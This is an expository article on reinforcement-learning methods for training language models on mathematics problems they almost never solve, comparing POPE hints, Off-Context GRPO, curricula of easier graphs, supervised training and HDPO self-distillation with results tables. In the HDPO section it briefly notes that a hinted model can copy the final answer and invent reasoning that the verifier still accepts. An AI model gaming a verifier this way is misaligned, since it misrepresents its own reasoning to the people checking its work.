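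In the larger experiment, part of the drop in accuracy could also be due simply to less training on each hard problem. For the same number of training steps, adding 256 easy problems halves how often each hard problem comes up, and adding 1,000 cuts it to about a fifth. Less training explains the early plateau less well, since a model that had only trained less on the hard problems should still be improving.

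### Starting from part of a solution

Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution to each hard problem. The researchers cut the solution at several evenly spaced points and keep the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt contains the problem, the opening and an instruction to study the opening and finish the solution.

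Training uses equal numbers of these guided prompts and the original, unguided ones. The human-written text is part of the prompt, so training reinforces only what the model writes after it.

Guidance can turn a problem with almost no gradient into a useful one. If it raises the pass rate from 0.5% to 20%, the chance that a group of eight is mixed rises from 4% to 83%. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule for a related method, which first draws K unguided responses and, if all of them fail, K_g guided revisions. With pass rates p and s, the chance of at least one success is

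1 − (1 − p)^K (1 − s)^(K_g)

This chance is higher than with K + K_g unguided responses exactly when s is greater than p. With four unguided and four guided responses and the same pass rates of 0.5% and 20%, it is 60%, compared with 4% for eight unguided responses. In the paper's simplified analysis, the hints tend to get weaker once the model is more likely than not to solve the problem at least once in K unguided attempts. For K = 8, this threshold is a pass rate of 8.3%.

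A success with a hint is useful only if the model later succeeds without one. Qu and colleagues explain this transfer in two stages. Guided training teaches the model to finish the solution from a promising intermediate point, so without guidance it only has to reach a similar point. Reasoning models make this easier because they often revisit earlier steps, so a guided response can restate the problem and rework the given opening in the model's own words, passing through states that the unguided model might also reach.

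To test this explanation, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the opening. It then solved more problems with guidance but fewer without it, as the explanation predicts. The instruction may have changed other aspects of the responses, but the result shows that success with guidance is a poor measure of what the model has learned.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second model to write several hints when every attempt in a group is wrong. The second model bases the hints on one of the failed attempts and a reference solution. The trainer scores each hint on whether it produces a learning signal and whether the benefit is likely to carry over to the problem without the hint.

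### What POPE achieved

The table gives POPE's results on the hard training problems and two 2025 competitions, AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). None of these tests used hints.

| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
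| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

POPE helped most on the hard problems in the mixed training sets, where it largely removed the damage from adding easy ones. It helped less on new problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the mix, guidance added 0.1 points on AIME and 3.4 on HMMT, where pass@16 also rose from 60.1% to 70.4%. Adding the easy problems improved AIME more than guidance did. Guidance may have helped more on HMMT because HMMT is the harder competition and the model had learned from hard problems. But AIME is a small test, and Qu and colleagues give a single score for each setting, so the smaller differences could be chance.

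Ordinary GRPO also did better on the hard problems than one would expect from the argument about zero gradients. It went from 0.6% to 13.6% without any help, so these problems were evidently very hard for the model but not impossible.

### Correcting for the hint

Another drawback of POPE's guided prompts is that they train the model for a situation it won't face in use. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, give the example of a model that can use either of two strategies. A shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while a robust strategy works, say, 30% of the time with or without it. Training on the guided prompt favours the shortcut, and so produces a model that always fails on the original problem. POPE reduces this risk by also training on unguided prompts, but those give no gradient until the model succeeds on them.

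The proposed correction is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. Let P(y) be the probability of response y without the hint and Q(y) its probability with the hint. The trainer samples from Q but multiplies each response's contribution by P(y)/Q(y). If a correct solution has probability 0.1 with the hint and 0.001 without it, its weight is 0.01, so a solution the model would rarely write without the hint contributes little to training.

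Let p and q be the pass rates without and with the hint. Among guided successes, the average weight is

Σ (Q(y)/q) × (P(y)/Q(y)) = p/q

where the sum runs over the correct responses. The same calculation for failures gives (1 − p)/(1 − q). If p is 0.5% and q is 20%, successes keep only 2.5% of their weight on average, while failures get 124%.

The exact correction therefore can't remove the original obstacle. With q as the baseline, the average corrected update is

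p(1 − q)S₊ − (1 − p)q S₋

where S₊ and S₋ are again the average scores of right and wrong unguided responses. Since (1 − p)S₋ equals −pS₊, this simplifies to pS₊, which is the true gradient of the unguided pass rate. It points in the right direction, but it is still nearly zero when p is. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues note that failures can still provide an update when p is close to zero. On average, though, that update disappears as well, because S₋ shrinks along with p. Guided sampling can make a tiny gradient easier to estimate, but the exact correction can't make it larger.

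The experiments use a less strict version that applies the correction to each token separately. Suppose a guided solution has 100 tokens, and each would be 5% less likely without the hint. Correcting the whole response at once would give it a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, but with separate corrections each token keeps 95% of its weight. This probably explains how the method can learn from problems with almost no unguided successes. However, the proof that the gradient is unbiased applies to the whole-response correction, so it doesn't cover this version.

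For each of three models, the experiments used MATH problems that the model had failed 64 times (595 problems for the largest model). They compared the proposed method with GRPO and with the researchers' own implementation of POPE, using solution openings of various lengths as hints. The test score is the average single-attempt accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Method | Hard training problems | Test average |
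|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| | POPE | 6.8% | 30.3% |
| | Off-Context GRPO | 6.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| | POPE | 6.1% | 24.0% |
| | Off-Context GRPO | 1.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 1.8% | 17.6% |
| | POPE | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| | Off-Context GRPO | 2.5% | 19.4% |

Off-Context GRPO has the best test average at every size, but models trained with POPE solve more of the hard training problems, by a wide margin at 3B. The correction may be counterproductive if the aim is to get first successes on specific problems. Much of the test gain comes from a single set of questions from China's university entrance exam, on which the 7B model scored 51.6%, compared with 44.0% for GRPO. The 7B results are averages over three seeds, while the smaller models had one run each.

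GRPO made almost no progress in the study by Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, although it raised accuracy to 13.6% in the POPE study. A likely reason is that their runs were shorter. They made four passes over 595 problems with 32 prompts per step, or about 75 steps, while the POPE runs lasted up to 1,000 steps.

A separate experiment shows that importance weights matter when the update leaves the hint out of the prompt. Without them, the trainer treated guided responses as if the model had written them unaided, the gradient grew, and the reward eventually collapsed. POPE avoids this error because it keeps the hint in the prompt for both sampling and updating.

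### Easier graphs that unlock harder ones

The graph-search experiments of Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that a model can get past a pass rate of zero without hints. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO, VinePPO, progress rewards and a method that rewards at least one success in N attempts. The model learned the task with all four methods on star graphs with three branches of three nodes, which it initially solved about 20% of the time, but its pass rate stayed at zero with all four on the hard graphs, which had ten branches of ten nodes.

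The progress rewards failed even when the second model used to judge each step could solve many of the hard graphs. About half of the steps then earned nonzero advantages, but the trained model often repeated characters or words until it reached its length limit. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models were so different that steps that helped the judge were of little use to the model being trained. The method that rewards one success in N attempts made training unstable because it gives failures very large negative weights when nearly every attempt fails.

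Changing the training data worked after changes to the algorithm had failed. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard ten-by-ten graphs. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs, and one trained on both sizes solved about 85%. Training on the easier graphs raised the pass rate on the hard ones from zero to a level at which nearly every group would contain both correct and incorrect answers, so ordinary reinforcement learning could then improve it further.

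Two other kinds of easy graph failed:

- With two branches of five nodes, the model often learned to explore only two branches and then commit to an answer. This works on the easy graphs but not on graphs with ten branches.
- With five branches of two nodes, the model could find the answer by looking up a single connection. It showed no sign of learning to follow a branch to its end and go back if it was the wrong one.

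In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Limited search alone doesn't explain the first failure, because exploring two of ten branches should still find the right one a fifth of the time. The model probably also had trouble following branches of ten nodes.

It is hard to tell in advance which easy problems will help, but that may not always be necessary. Training on an equal mixture of all four kinds of graph also led to success, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty. Their explanation is that once the model can reliably follow a branch and check the branches in turn, it only has to combine these skills instead of finding a long sequence of tokens by chance.

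### Why the two studies disagree

Adding easier problems helped the model solve the hard task in one study but hindered learning in the other. The most plausible reason is that the graph tasks share a single procedure. Learning to search five branches also helps a model search ten, so c is positive in the earlier formula and an easy problem speeds up learning on the hard one. Two competition problems, however, may need different ideas. A geometry problem that the model solves 30% of the time isn't a smaller version of a hard number theory problem, even if their texts look similar.

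The starting points differed too. The hard graphs gave no gradient, so any transfer was a gain. On POPE's hard problems, ordinary GRPO could already make progress, and adding easy problems slowed it. Even with 256 easy problems in the mix, accuracy on the hard ones still rose from 0.6% to 8.2%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could also already check its work and backtrack, so it had less to gain from practising such general habits than the small model in the graph study, which had to learn them.

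Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether their findings extend to mathematics. A good test would use families of mathematics problems in which the same method applies to increasingly long or complex cases. If the shared method is what matters, training on a family's easier problems should help the model solve the harder ones, while training on equally easy but unrelated problems should not.

### Learning from worked solutions

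The most direct way past the barrier is to train the model to reproduce a correct solution, y*. This supervised training raises log π(y* | x), whose gradient is the solution's score. The reinforcement-learning gradient, pS₊, vanishes as the pass rate p approaches zero, but the supervised gradient has no factor of p.

Even a little supervised training can be enough to start reinforcement learning. On a question-answering task used by Razin and colleagues, supervised training beforehand raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. Supervised training on 1% of the inputs, for 40% of the usual number of steps, achieved 96% of the reward obtained with full supervised training. The model needed only enough examples to start producing responses that earned different rewards, not an answer to every question. However, the task required short answers about stories, so these results are weak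 evidence of how many examples a model would need for mathematical reasoning.

In the POPE study, the same approach harmed a modern model working on hard mathematics. After supervised training on complete human solutions, the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%, and its accuracy on the hard problems was 2.0%. Qu and colleagues note that people write solutions very differently from the model's own long reasoning. Prolonged training made the model memorize the human solutions, and stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either style.

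A gentler form of supervised training combined the human-written opening with a correct ending written by the model. It reached 5.1% on the hard problems, well below the 13.6% from ordinary GRPO. When Qu and colleagues continued training such a model with reinforcement learning, its entropy stayed low and it solved barely more of the hard problems than GRPO without the supervised stage.

This supports the objection that imitation can cap later gains. Supervised training concentrates probability on one way of writing a solution. If that way doesn't work for the model on a new problem, its rollouts all fail similarly, and reinforcement learning has no better rollout to reinforce. Imitating a stronger model can also limit the student to what its teacher can do. But the experiments used human-written solutions and one base model. Solutions closer to the model's own style might cause less harm,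 although Qu and colleagues consider long reasoning examples of that kind too expensive to collect for many hard problems.

### Mixing expert solutions into the group

Instead of a separate supervised stage, a trainer can place an expert solution in the group as if the model had written it. An all-wrong group then becomes a mixed one, with the expert solution as its only success. But the expert text may contain many tokens the model considers very unlikely. Such tokens have large scores, so a few of them can dominate the update.

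Qu and colleagues tried a 2025 method of this kind, LUFFY, on their hard problems but couldn't get it to train stably with human solutions, so there is no direct comparison with POPE. LUFFY might work better with expert solutions to which the model assigns higher probability.

*HDPO* (Ding, 2026) uses the model as its own teacher. When all rollouts for a problem fail, the trainer adds the reference solution to the prompt, has the model write new responses, and keeps only the correct ones. It then trains the model, now prompted without the solution, to match the next-token probabilities that it gives along those responses when the solution is in the prompt. The teacher and student in this self-distillation have the same parameters and differ only in their prompts. Ding proves that this gives the gap between them a smaller upper bound than with a separate teacher, which should make the teacher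 easier to imitate.

Ding tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. A weight λ sets the strength of the distillation, and the teacher uses either the current parameters or the initial ones.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.2% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| HDPO, current teacher, λ = 0.01 | 65.1% | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| HDPO, current teacher, λ = 0.1 | 62.9% | 78.6% | 83.6% |
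| HDPO, initial teacher, λ = 0.01 | 65.2% | 78.1% | 82.2% |
| HDPO, initial teacher, λ = 0.1 | 63.0% | 78.1% | 84.0% |

The gains are small. Stronger distillation raised pass@8 by 1.4 to 1.7 points but lowered single-attempt accuracy by more than two. Each figure is the best of about 200 evaluations during a run, chosen separately for each column, which exaggerates small differences. Ding repeated the runs on other hardware and found that only the pass@8 gains at the higher distillation weight replicated well.

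These scores also come from a general validation set, so they don't measure how many of the all-wrong training problems became solvable. A model given the solution can copy the final answer and invent the reasoning, and the verifier would still accept the response.

### New ability or a small pass rate

When a model solves a problem for the first time, it may have learned something new, or it may have had a small chance of success all along. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model can already do. In principle, the softmax gives every possible response some probability, so the pass rate is never exactly zero if the model samples from its full distribution. The practical question is whether the pass rate was high enough for ordinary sampling to find a success.

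The untrained model could already solve some of the hard problems in the POPE study, though rarely. Failing a problem 128 times in a row is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a pass rate of up to 2.3%. When Qu and colleagues tested the untrained model again, its average pass rate on these problems was 0.57% and its pass@16 was 7.4%, which requires successes on at least 19 of the 256 problems. Training raised pass@16 to 42.5%, which is a real improvement, but much of it could come from making rare successes more common. Similarly, the untrained 7B model solved 0.7% of the problems that Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues chose after 64 failures, when given a single new attempt at each.

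A higher pass@k after training doesn't settle the question either. In *Learning from Failures*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to correct its own failed attempts as well as to solve problems from scratch. Its pass@32 averaged 85.6% on three competition sets, compared with 78% to 79% for GRPO with two batch sizes. They interpret this as evidence of expanded reasoning ability. But pass@32 also rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. If a problem's pass rate rises from 1% to 5%, for example, its pass@32 rises from 28% to 81%. Their method also favours problems of medium difficulty, so it wasn't designed for problems that the model never solves.

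Better evidence would require many more attempts with the untrained model. To rule out a pass rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 30,000 failures in a row on a problem, or 7.7 million rollouts for a set of 256 problems. A success could also be a lucky guess, especially when the answer is a small whole number, so the researcher would have to check the reasoning too.

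The graph task is the clearest case of a new ability. The model never found a correct path when it trained only on the hard graphs, but after practice on smaller ones it solved 65% of the hard graphs. It could probably already carry out the individual steps, such as looking up a connection. On the smaller graphs, where it could already earn a reward, it learned a procedure for combining those steps reliably over longer paths.
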